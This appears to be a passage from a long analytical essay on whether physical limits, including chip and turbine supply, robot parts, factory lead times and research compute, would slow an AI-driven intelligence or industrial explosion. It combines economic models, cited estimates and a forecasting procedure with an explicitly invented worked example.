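The model's broad industry categories can hide shortages of specific parts, such as gears for robots. Binder has no data on a humanoid robot industry, so the model uses a weighted average of existing industries: 40% machinery, 30% electronics, 20% motor vehicles and 10% electrical equipment. In the around-the-clock scenario, this produces more than 20 million robots by about the fourth year. Binder notes that Denain and Rivière reached broadly similar numbers by counting parts. However, their estimate relied on gear makers expanding 10- to 30-fold. The model doesn't capture that shortage because it treats gears like any other machinery.

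Measuring in dollars instead of tonnes or kilowatt-hours doesn't affect the result when each industry makes one product, because prices cancel out. If the price of electricity doubled in the two-industry economy, a dollar of machinery would need $0.50 of electricity instead of $0.25, but a dollar of electricity would need only $2 of equipment instead of $4. The total would still be $180 billion and the growth rate 0.40. Prices don't cancel out when an industry sells many products and growth requires more of an unusual one. For example, when an American chipmaker buys a Dutch EUV machine, the purchase counts as industrial machinery, and in the model American factories can make more EUV machines with the average methods of that category.

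### Comparison with techno-economic analysis

Binder's main calculation is a conditional estimate, like the cost studies of cultured meat, but it uses methods that whole industries already ran in 2017 rather than an untested process. The tables therefore include the scrap, breakdowns and idle hours of real factories, so most of the modeled economy can't fail the way cultured meat has. Techno-economic analyses take input prices as given, whereas Binder's modeled economy has to make nearly every input itself.

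The exceptions are the robots and the AI. The $30,000 price of a robot body is an assumption about mass production based on the cost of cars, much like the Department of Energy's price for a fuel cell at 500,000 units a year. The table of growth rates shows that a tenfold error in the robot price wouldn't ruin the result. But the growth rates wouldn't apply if the robots couldn't do the work reliably.

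Leontief's steel projection is good evidence that input-output tables can predict what industries will need over five years of fairly ordinary change. It is weaker evidence about an economy whose machinery industry has grown many times faster than the rest. New plants might perform worse than the 2017 average while operators gained experience, or they might perform better. Binder estimates that methods better suited to cheap robot labor, such as using lighter equipment that lasts only a few years, could cut the doubling time to four to eight months. Some of that reduction comes from methods that American companies used in 1947, when factories had more workers and less machinery.

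The last part of the series comes much closer to a techno-economic analysis. Binder designed a solar power system meant to reproduce as fast as physics and engineering allow. Its panels are plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square meter and would last a year. Robots would unroll the film on the ground and staple it down. With iron-air batteries and 1,000 kilometers of transmission lines, the system would take about ten days to generate as much energy as was used to make it. Including the factories and delays, it could double in about 16 days.

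No company makes that film at commercial scale. One of the battery's catalysts would have to last a year, but researchers have tested it for only hundreds of hours. Binder also used an AI model, Claude, to work out how light each factory could be. *The AI Industrial Explosion* presents the result as a limit on how fast energy supply could grow, and Binder says robots and chips, which have longer supply chains, could be more constraining.

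## Whether better software can make up for scarce hardware

Binder's estimate of four to five years for the first doubling is about machines and buildings. AI could become far more capable during that time, or before it begins, without any new factories. If AI improved its own software fast enough, a company could reach superintelligence with the chips it already had. Shortages of EUV machines, turbines and robot gears would then mainly affect what happened afterward.

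### More ability from the same chips

A better training method has much the same effect as extra chips. If it reaches a given level of ability with a third of the computing power, a company that adopts it can do what would once have taken three times as many chips. Forecasters therefore track effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, estimate its yearly growth from three trends:

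$$1.5\ \text{(cheaper computing)} \times 2.5\ \text{(more spending)} \times 3\ \text{(better algorithms)} \approx 11$$

They round this down to 10. Even if spending stopped growing, they expect the cost of a given AI job to fall at least fourfold a year, so a job that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $240,000 in six years. Part of that saving requires buying newer chips. With a fixed stock of chips, better algorithms alone would reduce the computing needed for the job about 730-fold over the same period.

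A software intelligence explosion requires AI to speed up this trend. Once AI can do AI research, a more efficient algorithm lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and they find the next improvement sooner. But improvements get harder to find. Economists compare the two effects with a number $r$, roughly how many times efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles. If $r$ is above 1 and AI labor is the only input that matters, progress accelerates.

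*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates of $r$ between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If researchers working in parallel don't get in each other's way, each doubling of efficiency would take 11% less time than the last at $r = 1.2$, and 28% less at $r = 1.9$. At the higher value, any number of doublings would take less than 3.6 times as long as the first one alone, until progress reached some physical limit. The review finds mixed evidence on whether a shortage of computing power would prevent this acceleration.

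### Experiments need chips too

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and on a fixed stock of chips they can't get more computing power to do it. Amdahl's law, which limited Duraisamy's aviation example to a 1.4-fold speedup, gives the most pessimistic estimate of how much that matters. If AI makes a fraction $f$ of a process $s$ times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of:

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

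If AI made thinking and coding instant, a research project that needs three months of thinking and coding and seven months of experiments would take seven months instead of ten.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a forecast from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, applies Amdahl's law to the tasks researchers do. With 99% of those tasks automated, the last 1% limits the gain in research labor to 100-fold. The forecast treats a chip shortage as a less strict limit, because it assumes that extra labor can always make up for some missing computing power.

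Researchers who are short of chips can plan experiments more carefully, test ideas on smaller models and drop weak ideas sooner. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how well that works. Economists often combine research computing $K$ and research labor $L$ in a production function with a constant elasticity, shown here with equal weights:

$$F = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

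$F$ is the resulting research effort. Set both inputs to 1 today and keep $K$ there, because the hardware is fixed. If $\sigma$ is below 1, the exponent on $L$ is negative, so the labor term shrinks toward zero as AI labor becomes unlimited. Research effort then approaches a ceiling:

$$F_{\max} = 2^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

The ceiling is 2 at an elasticity of 0.5 and 16 at 0.8. At 1 or above there is none.

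| Elasticity | Research effort with 10 times the labor | 100 times | A million times | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 14 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | 320,000 | No limit |

With a hundred times the labor, research effort is less than twice as high at an elasticity of 1 as at 0.8, even though it has a ceiling only at 0.8. Whether the elasticity is below 1 therefore matters more for the end of a takeoff than for its beginning.

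(These ceilings are lower than Erdil and Besiroglu's bottleneck formula would give. If half of all tasks resisted automation, their formula would allow a fourfold rise at an elasticity of 0.5, because workers could leave the automated tasks and help with the others. Chips that already run experiments can't be reassigned in that way.)

Ability could still jump sharply even if research effort hits a ceiling. Suppose each unit of effort adds a fixed amount of algorithmic efficiency, a simple case of $r = 1$, and efficiency is now growing at a rate that would triple it in a year. If AI raised research effort 16-fold and effort then stayed constant, efficiency would reach 19 times its starting level after one year, but percentage growth would then slow, bringing it to 36 times after two years and 54 times after three. If effort only doubled, efficiency would rise 3.2-fold in the first year, slightly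 more than the threefold rise on the existing trend.

### Two estimates that disagree

Nobody has measured this elasticity in an experiment. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated it from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When computing gets cheaper compared with wages, a company will use more computing per employee, and it will go further in that direction if one can easily replace the other. In their equation, $H$ is the number of employees, $w$ the wage and $p$ the price of computing:

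$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{p} + \text{constant}$$

With an elasticity of 2, for example, a company should use four times as much computing per employee when wages double relative to the price of computing. Computing became much cheaper, and companies used far more of it per employee. Fitting the equation to 27 yearly observations gives an elasticity of 2.58, so abundant AI labor could largely make up for scarce chips.

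But the models that companies train also became much larger. If an experiment is informative only when it is nearly as large as the best current model, each experiment now needs more computing, and its price has risen faster than wages even though each calculation has become cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu count frontier-scale experiments instead of raw computing, they estimate an elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, adding researchers does not speed up progress unless they can also run more experiments.

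The estimate of 2.58 is more relevant if researchers can learn most of what matters from small models, and the estimate near zero is more relevant if ideas that work on small models often fail on large ones. In Whitfill and Wu's theory, an elasticity below 1 permits a software intelligence explosion only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. They consider that implausible, partly because a constant number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without help from AI.

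Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of frontier-scale experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that it could make the estimate near zero badly wrong. The regression behind that estimate also uses training computing to explain a figure calculated from training computing, so its close fit is weak evidence for it.

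The assumed ratio may be far off. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. An error in the ratio doesn't matter if the ratio was equally wrong every year, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it was.

The estimate of 2.58 rests on better data but isn't stable either. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onward, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing differently. They call the results of such checks qualitatively similar, although 0.89 is below the dividing line of 1. With equal weights, a value of 0.89 would still allow research effort to rise about 300-fold.

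AI companies could settle much of this question by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper alternative of asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

### How recent models treat computing power

One way past a bottleneck is to buy more hardware with the money AI earns. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and only 5% of other sectors leads to a singularity, when growth becomes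 infinite, within six years.

Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if AI takes over tasks fast enough. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes a similar mechanism. The tasks in AI research are complements, so a neglected one holds back the rest, but each improvement in AI shrinks the share of them that only humans can do. Under Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, halving that share at an elasticity of 0.5 would raise the ceiling fourfold.

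An AI that learns new tasks is a good answer to a shortage of human skills, but it helps less with a shortage of chips, because learning doesn't give it more computing power for experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* explicitly leaves out limits on computing for training and experiments.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether AI's effect on its own development is already strong enough to sustain acceleration. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. A 2.7-fold increase in effective compute raises a model's score by about 6.5 points. They assume that $r$ is about 1, since algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Progress would then sustain its own acceleration if each extra point increased research effort by at least:

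$$\frac{1}{6.5} \approx 15\%$$

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic staff surveyed in 2026 said that AI made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, that is a gain of 9% per point:

$$4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$$

The total gain would have had to be about 12-fold to reach the threshold. Even 9% per point is probably too high for the period as a whole, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because labor is only one part of research effort. If labor made up a third of that effort, a fourfold gain in labor would raise the total only 1.6-fold, or 3% per point. But AI's usefulness has been growing faster recently than an average over 16 points shows, and Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out self-sustaining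 acceleration in the near future.

AI systems that do research also need chips to run, so if the number of chips is fixed, each additional AI researcher leaves less computing power for experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

### A forecast that was too slow

In the *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, automated coding also helps less as a company runs short of computing power for experiments. The fastest takeoffs come from better research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, because it lets a company learn more from each one. Once AI matches the best human researchers, some simulations reach superintelligence within months, while in others progress stalls until the company gets more chips.

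The model doesn't include AI's effect on chip production or the wider economy, so Eli Lifland, one of its creators, adjusted its results by judgment. The model gave a 43% chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence in under three years. Lifland raised that to 60%, partly because AI might speed up hardware production and partly because companies with abundant AI labor could turn to research that needs less computing.

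*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added another constraint: a software improvement yields a better model only after the company has trained one with it. This reduced the estimated chance of a very fast takeoff.

AI progress then sped up more than the model had predicted. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR estimated Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of that. They now all expect that in 2027 a company will probably have AI that makes its human researchers unnecessary,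 unless companies deliberately slow down.

This is some evidence against a severe shortage of computing power for research, but the range is wide. Suppose training computing kept growing fourfold a year and algorithms had previously improved threefold. For overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast, algorithms would have to be improving 2.6 times as fast as before:

$$\frac{1.7\,(\ln 4 + \ln 3) - \ln 4}{\ln 3} \approx 2.6$$

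With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, research effort can at most double, so a factor of 2.6 would be evidence against that elasticity. But at the bottom of METR's range, the same calculation gives a factor of about 1.5, which is consistent even with an elasticity of 0.5.

### How far software could go

Even a loop with no bottleneck must eventually stop. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates how many more factors of ten in effective compute could come from three sources. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each source alone would be enough to sustain accelerating progress.

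| Source of improvement | Factors of ten left | Chance that it sustains acceleration alone |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 12 | 50% |
| Chip technology | About 6 | 65% |
| Chip production, with energy captured on Earth | About 5 | 80% |

Forethought's software estimate starts from the human brain, which does about 10²⁴ operations in a lifetime of learning. Forethought assumed that training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ operations, each about as useful as one in a brain, so matching the brain's efficiency would reduce the computation needed by five orders of magnitude. Because brains learn from poor data and evolved under biological constraints, Forethought thinks software could surpass that efficiency by another four to ten orders of magnitude. The total gain would then be 9 to 15 orders of magnitude.

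In its analysis of chip production, Forethought estimates that AI uses 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity and that this share could rise 100-fold. Solar power on Earth could increase the total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases could multiply the electricity available to AI by 300,000, or a little over five factors of ten.

These figures are rough, and the software range alone spans a factor of a million. They suggest that software has far more room for improvement than chip production does, but they don't show how quickly anyone could make those improvements. At the historical rate of threefold a year, improving software by 12 factors of ten would take 25 years.

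Forethought is most confident in the loop that needs factories, although it is the slowest. In a review of the economics of advanced AI, Trammell and Korinek similarly find that fully automating production would dramatically raise economic growth by itself, while automating research might not.

### If spending on chips stops growing

Another objection is that algorithms have improved so quickly only because companies kept buying more chips. Spending that grew 2.5-fold a year would rise almost 10,000-fold in a decade. Unless AI makes the economy grow explosively, growth in spending on computing has to slow at some point. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, expected growth in training computing and human labor to slow, before allowing for any help from AI. A shortage of electricity alone could reduce growth in AI computing power to about 1.6-fold a year by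 the end of the decade.

If algorithms kept improving threefold a year while training computing grew 1.6-fold instead of fourfold, effective compute would grow 4.8-fold a year instead of 12-fold. It would double 63% as often. But algorithmic progress would probably slow too, because companies would add less computing for experiments. If research effort stopped growing, algorithms would improve 2.1-fold in the first year, 1.5-fold in the second and 1.3-fold in the third, in the simple case of $r = 1$.

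Some algorithmic improvements may also be useful only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Gundlach and colleagues (2025) which found that training efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. They illustrate the danger with an extreme formula, in which ability $C$ depends on algorithms $A$ and training computing $T$:

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

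If $A$ and $T$ both start at 10, ability is 100. Raising $A$ to 1,000 does not increase ability while $T$ stays at 10. A company with brilliant algorithms would not benefit from them until it got more chips.

Cunningham and colleagues also offer the reply that companies had little reason to look for algorithms suited to small training runs while they could afford ever larger ones. If chips became the limit, human and AI researchers could concentrate on using them better, as university laboratories already do to some extent. There is little evidence of how much this could help, because no leading company has had to try it.

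The slowdown argument is strongest if growth in spending ends before AI can do most AI research, because progress would then depend on human researchers with little additional computing power. If AI research is automated first, AI labor could offset at least part of the slowdown.

### Superintelligence with today's factories

An AI that becomes superhuman at improving algorithms won't necessarily become as good at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help AI research, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Work in software and mathematics is easy to check automatically, so AI can practice it in large volumes. AI could make rapid progress in those areas while remaining much weaker at running a mine or a hospital. But they allow that a narrow system might discover a much better way to learn, which would quickly make it broadly capable.

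Even a broadly capable AI would have to wait for some physical work. If a project needs two processes and their costs add up, its overall efficiency $A$ depends on the efficiency of each:

$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

Cunningham and colleagues use this formula for two kinds of algorithm, but it applies equally well to designing a machine and testing it. Suppose $A_1$ (testing) and $A_2$ (design) both start at 2, so $A$ is 1. If AI makes design a thousand times as efficient and leaves testing unchanged, $A$ rises to just under 2. Further improvements in design then have almost no effect on $A$.

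The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) models how AI affects research in any field, from cancer drugs to software. In his model, the benefit depends on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. By Amdahl's law, an AI that does 60% of the work ten times as fast speeds up a project 2.2 times, more than an infinitely fast AI could by doing 30% of the work. More intelligence would help most where it let AI take over more tasks, for example by replacing a physical test with a simulation.

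Robots could let AI do more laboratory work and run many tests at once, but they couldn't shorten every test. Growing a batch of cultured meat takes weeks no matter who supervises it, and engineers have to expose a reactor wall to neutrons for years to learn how it ages. AI research has fewer such delays because a data center can run many of its experiments in hours or days. A software intelligence explosion is therefore more plausible than an equally sudden acceleration in medicine or materials.

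If superintelligence arrived in 2027, it would start with the factories, power plants and robots that people had already built. It could plan their expansion far better than people do, and it might find substitutes for the scarcest parts. But at present lead times, a large gas turbine ordered on the day it arrived would be delivered in 2032 or 2033.

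## How to put physical limits into a forecast

Lead times are useful for forecasts about equipment that already works. They would have been little help with cultured meat or fusion, because nobody knew how many rounds of testing remained. Before estimating how long an input will take to produce, a forecaster has to judge whether the production process works outside a laboratory and whether anyone will pay to expand it.

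### The cases side by side

The entries in this table are judgments based on each technology's history. The cycle times for solar panels, batteries and turbines are guesses.

| Technology | Proven at pilot scale? | Units | One round of trial and error | Paying market at early prices? | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultured meat | Partly | Repeated batches in large tanks | About six weeks | Tiny | Ordinary meat |
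| Fuel-cell cars | Yes | Small, repeated | Months | Small, often subsidized | Gasoline and battery cars |
| Fusion power | No | Large, one-off | Years | None | Every other power plant |
| Solar panels | Yes | Small, repeated | Weeks to months | Yes, with subsidies | Other power plants |
| Lithium-ion batteries | Yes | Small, repeated | Months | Yes | Gasoline engines, in cars |
| AI chips | Yes | Small, repeated, from huge factories | Months | Very large | Older chips, in part |
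| Gas turbines | Yes | Large, repeated | Probably years | Yes | Fuel cells, or solar with batteries |
| Humanoid robots | For a few tasks | Small, repeated | Weeks for software, longer for a production line | Small | Human workers |

Chips and gas turbines differ from cultured meat and fusion mainly in having a proven process and eager buyers. Fuel-cell cars had a proven process but no eager buyers. Humanoid robots can't yet do most jobs and have few buyers who would put them to work, so they are closer to cultured meat than to chips.

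The other features distinguish the cases less well. A full-scale batch of cultured meat takes about six weeks, less time than a wafer spends in a chip factory, so slow experiments can't be the main reason cultured meat stalled while chipmaking grew. Chipmakers could pay for thousands of slow experiments by selling the previous generation of chips. Substitutes can help or hurt an industry's growth. Cheap chicken gives shoppers a reason to ignore cultured meat, while fuel cells let a data center open without waiting for a turbine.

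None of these features shows how fast an industry can expand. For example, EUV machines work and customers want more of them, but only one company makes them.

Duraisamy's aviation example and the forum debate about cultured meat are both about what AI could do for another technology. Fuel cells and fusion reactors are a weak comparison for AI itself, because AI models already work, bring in a lot of revenue and improve within months. They are a more reasonable comparison for robots and for any new manufacturing process that a forecast assumes AI will invent.

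### First plants cost more and produce less

The best evidence about new processes comes from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. In *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*, Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981) used confidential records from 34 firms on 44 chemical, oil and minerals plants in North America, most of them the first of their kind. They compared 106 cost estimates with the plants' final costs, after adjusting for inflation, changes in planned output, new regulations, strikes and bad weather.

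Cost estimates made during research averaged only 49% of the final cost, though companies usually assumed they would be within 40% of it. Estimates made after detailed engineering averaged 93%. Inflation and other outside events explained only about a quarter of the total underestimation. Most of the rest came from how new the technology was, how little the company knew about the site and how complex the plant was.

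Merrow and colleagues fitted an equation for $R$, the estimate divided by the final cost:

$$R = 1.122 - 0.00297N - 0.02125I - 0.01137S + 0.00111C - kP$$

Here $N$ is the percentage of the estimated cost that goes on commercially unproven technology, $I$ rates trouble with impurities from 0 to 5, $S$ is the number of process steps, and $C$ is the completeness of the estimate from 0 to 100. $P$ rates how well the project is defined, from 2 for a fully defined project to 8 for one with no site or engineering. The coefficient of $P$, $k$, is 0.040 for a process proven at least at demonstration scale and 0.064 for one still in development.

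Suppose two plants each have six steps, a completeness score of 35 and a definition score of 7. The first uses only proven technology and has no impurity problems, which gives $R = 0.81$, so a $100 million estimate would become a final cost of $123 million. In the second, new technology makes up 60% of the cost, the impurity score is 4, and the process is still in development. This gives $R = 0.38$, so the same estimate would become $260 million. The second plant resembles a cultured meat factory, where waste from the cells builds up in the tank. However, the equation is half a century old and comes from a different industry.

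The equation explains 83% of the variation in the ratio, but it would probably do worse on new plants, because the RAND team chose its variables after trying many others on the same data. The sample also includes only completed plants, so it provides no evidence about abandoned projects.

Plants also produced less than planned. Financial plans normally assumed that a plant would run at 85–95% of its design capacity. Of 43 plants with production records, 22 ran below 85% in their second six months, and almost a quarter ran below 50%. If a plant costs twice as much as expected and produces half as much, the capital cost per unit of output is four times the estimate.

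Plants performed much better when more of the engineers' equations for the flow of heat and materials came from data on existing plants rather than from theory (a correlation of 0.76). They performed worse the more new steps they had (−0.67). Merrow and colleagues found no relation between performance and a plant's size. AI could make a large difference if its simulations became as reliable as measurements from a working plant, but testing whether they were would require building a few plants.

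A copy of a working turbine factory uses little unproven technology, so RAND's largest corrections don't apply to it. They would apply to a new way of making robot gears, and to some extent to each new generation of chips.

### Repeated units and one-off projects

*Four Ways to Scale Up* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) argues that big ventures succeed when they consist of repeated modules that a team can finish quickly, because people learn from each one before building the next. One example is a program that built 20,000 schools and classrooms in Nepal from a few standard designs and finished years early. Flyvbjerg helped plan it, so he isn't a neutral judge. Another example is Tesla's battery factory in Nevada, which Tesla designed as 21 blocks that could each start operating once it was built. Construction began in late 2014, and part of the factory was making home batteries by the third quarter of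 2015. Flyvbjerg says a project of that size normally takes five to seven years to begin operating.

His later book, *How Big Things Get Done*, draws on records of more than 16,000 projects of 25 types. Friedemann, in *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy*, quotes the book's figures for average cost overrun after inflation: 1% for solar power, 120% for nuclear power, 157% for the Olympic Games and 238% for nuclear waste storage. Hurley reports that Benjamin Sovacool, Hanee Ryu and colleagues at Boston University found a similar pattern among 662 energy projects in 83 countries. The average project cost 40% more than planned and finished almost two years late. Nuclear plants cost about twice their budget, while solar farms and transmission lines often finished early or under budget.

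The Boston University team found significant overruns and delays at gas-fired plants, whereas fossil fuel plants in Flyvbjerg's data usually stay close to budget, according to Inside Climate News' *What Lego—Yes, Lego—Can Teach Us About Avoiding Energy Project Boondoggles*. The team also found that the risk of overruns rose significantly for projects larger than 1,561 megawatts. The gas plant planned at Portsmouth would be almost six times that size, but its two or three dozen similar turbines could start running in stages.

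Projects of a kind that usually stays close to budget can still take many years. Flyvbjerg measures overruns from the final decision to build, and getting permits may already have taken years by then. Transmission lines have the second-best record on cost in his data, yet a new long-distance line in the United States takes about ten years.

Software projects are at least as risky as construction. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2025), in *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk*, compared 23 types of project and found that information technology had the most extreme overruns. According to Percival, only about 41% of the IT projects went over budget, but the 18% that went over by more than half exceeded it by an average of 453%. These percentages don't carry over to training an AI model, which is very different from replacing a government's payroll system. They are still a reason not to assume that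 a software schedule is reliable just because the project needs no factory.

Costs also fall faster for some designs than for others. Malhotra and Schmidt (2020), in *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*, reviewed published learning rates for 12 low-carbon technologies and attributed the differences to how complex the design is and how much builders must customize it for each site or user. According to a summary from IIT Delhi, Malhotra's university, complex technologies improve slowly because engineers find it very hard to simulate them or test them in a laboratory. Solar panels and LEDs are simple and standardized compared with nuclear plants.

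Chips don't fit this theory neatly. They need thousands of process steps, yet transistors have one of the fastest learning rates on record. Standardization probably explains much of this speed, since a factory makes the same chip millions of times. Malhotra and Schmidt say researchers still need a systematic way to measure both characteristics, so it would be premature to calculate a learning rate for humanoid robots from a complexity score.

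### A procedure for forecasters

These findings suggest a way to add physical limits to a forecast of AI takeoff:

1. List the inputs the forecast depends on, including any part that only one or two companies make.
2. For each input, record current output, the lead time for new capacity and the fastest rate at which the industry has expanded. If the process has never run in a factory, estimate the chance that it won't work at all.
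3. Mark the steps that AI could shorten. Design, permit applications and fault-finding are good candidates. Hardening concrete and processing wafers are not.
4. Look for substitutes that buyers would accept at several times today's price.
5. Forecast AI's abilities and its physical effects separately, then combine the two.
6. Choose indicators that would reveal an error early.

For a working industry, the time needed to reach a target is roughly:

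$$T = L + D\,\log_2\left(\frac{\text{target output}}{\text{present output}}\right)$$

$L$ is the lead time before new capacity starts producing, and $D$ is the doubling time after that.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose AGI arrives with robots that can do most factory work, and a forecaster wants to know when industry could make and power four million new robots a year. Every number in this example is invented. Each industry's output is given as the number of new robots it could supply a year.

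| Input | Present output | Lead time | Doubling time | Years to target | Years to target with AI's help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gears | 0.5 million | 1 year | 1 year | 4 | 3 |
| Chips | 2 million | 2 years | 3 years | 5 | 4 |
| Turbines | 1 million | 3 years | 2 years | 7 | 5 |

The last column assumes that AI cuts the lead time and doubling time to 0.75 years each for gears, to 1.5 and 2.5 years for chips, and to 2 and 1.5 years for turbines. Since every robot needs all three inputs, the slowest one determines the date. AI moves that date from seven years away to five.

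Next, the forecaster considers substitutes. If solar panels and batteries could power half of the new robots within three years, turbine makers would have to double their output only once, which would take 3.5 years. Chips would then be the slowest input, at four years, so making turbines faster would no longer help.

In this example, if new gear factories ran at half their planned output, gear makers would need one more doubling of capacity but would still reach the target in 3.75 years, before chip makers do. The same shortfall in chip factories would delay everything by 2.5 years.

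To combine this with a forecast of AI's abilities, suppose there is a 25% chance that AGI arrives at the start of 2028, a 50% chance of 2031 and a 25% chance of 2036. Suppose also that the physical delay is equally likely to be four years or seven. The chance of AGI by the start of 2035 is 75%, but the chance of four million robots a year by then is only 50%:

$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.50 \times 0.5 + 0.25 \times 0 = 0.50$$

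A more careful version would shorten the delay for later arrivals, because factories would have had more years of ordinary growth.

Equipment orders are a useful early indicator because they come years before the output. For chips, a forecaster could track how many EUV machines ASML ships, and for turbines, how many reservations become firm contracts. Once a new factory opens, its output in the second six months is a good test of whether the process works as planned.

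### Several inputs at once

Forecasts often depend on several things arriving on time. If three inputs each have a 70% chance of doing so and are independent, the chance that all three do is much lower:

$$0.7^3 = 0.343$$

Substitutes can considerably raise the chance that all three needs are met. If each input has a substitute with a 50% chance of being ready when the original is late, the chance of meeting each need rises to 85%, and the chance of meeting all three rises to 61%.

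The inputs may also share causes of success or delay. Suppose there is an even chance that investors are confident, in which case each input has a 95% chance of being on time. If investors are nervous, the chance is 45%. Each input still has a 70% chance overall, but all three are on time 47% of the time:

$$\frac{0.95^3 + 0.45^3}{2} \approx 0.47$$

If the three always succeeded or failed together, the combined chance would be 70%. It could be as low as 10% if they competed for something scarce, such as transformers, so that one project's success delayed another. A forecaster who knows just the three separate chances can therefore conclude only that the combined chance is between 10% and 70%.

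A substitute for a scarce input may run into the same shortage. The World Economic Forum's *AI data centres are generating their own power* (2026) notes that on-site power can relieve the local grid but may move costs and bottlenecks elsewhere. Fuel cells and turbines, for example, can depend on the same gas pipeline.

An input that misses its date may still arrive later. If all three inputs are two years late and companies build them at the same time, the total delay is two years rather than six. The 34% figure is therefore a good reason to doubt a schedule in which everything arrives on time, but it is poor evidence that robots will never be plentiful.

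### Forecasters have underestimated AI

The strongest objection to this cautious approach is that cautious forecasts of AI itself have done badly. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated AI the most. Experts underestimated it less, and AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic.

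Some of the errors were very large. In a 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. These problems are some of the hardest in mathematics, and according to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd blames his own errors partly on assuming that a recent acceleration might fade, much as the IEA assumed that solar installations would stop growing.

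Forecasts over shorter periods were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a survey whose median forecast was a 40% score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2025. The actual score was 40.7%. Todd had forecast a score of only 32% for a year after that. But the survey's forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was 20 percentage points too low.

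Most of these forecasts concern what AI can do and what customers pay for it. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large economy-wide effects on output or employment by now, and they were right. That supports making separate forecasts for AI's abilities and its physical effects, but it isn't strong evidence that physical limits will hold once AI can do far more.

Todd's results still matter for physical forecasts, because higher revenue pays for more factories. Developers, for example, have been building American data centers much faster than Epoch AI expected in 2024. But faster growth in demand also lengthened the wait for turbines. If the executives in *AI power demand underestimated, say 81% of energy executives* (Essaid, 2026) are right, utilities have a reason to build more, but the present shortage is worse than it looks.

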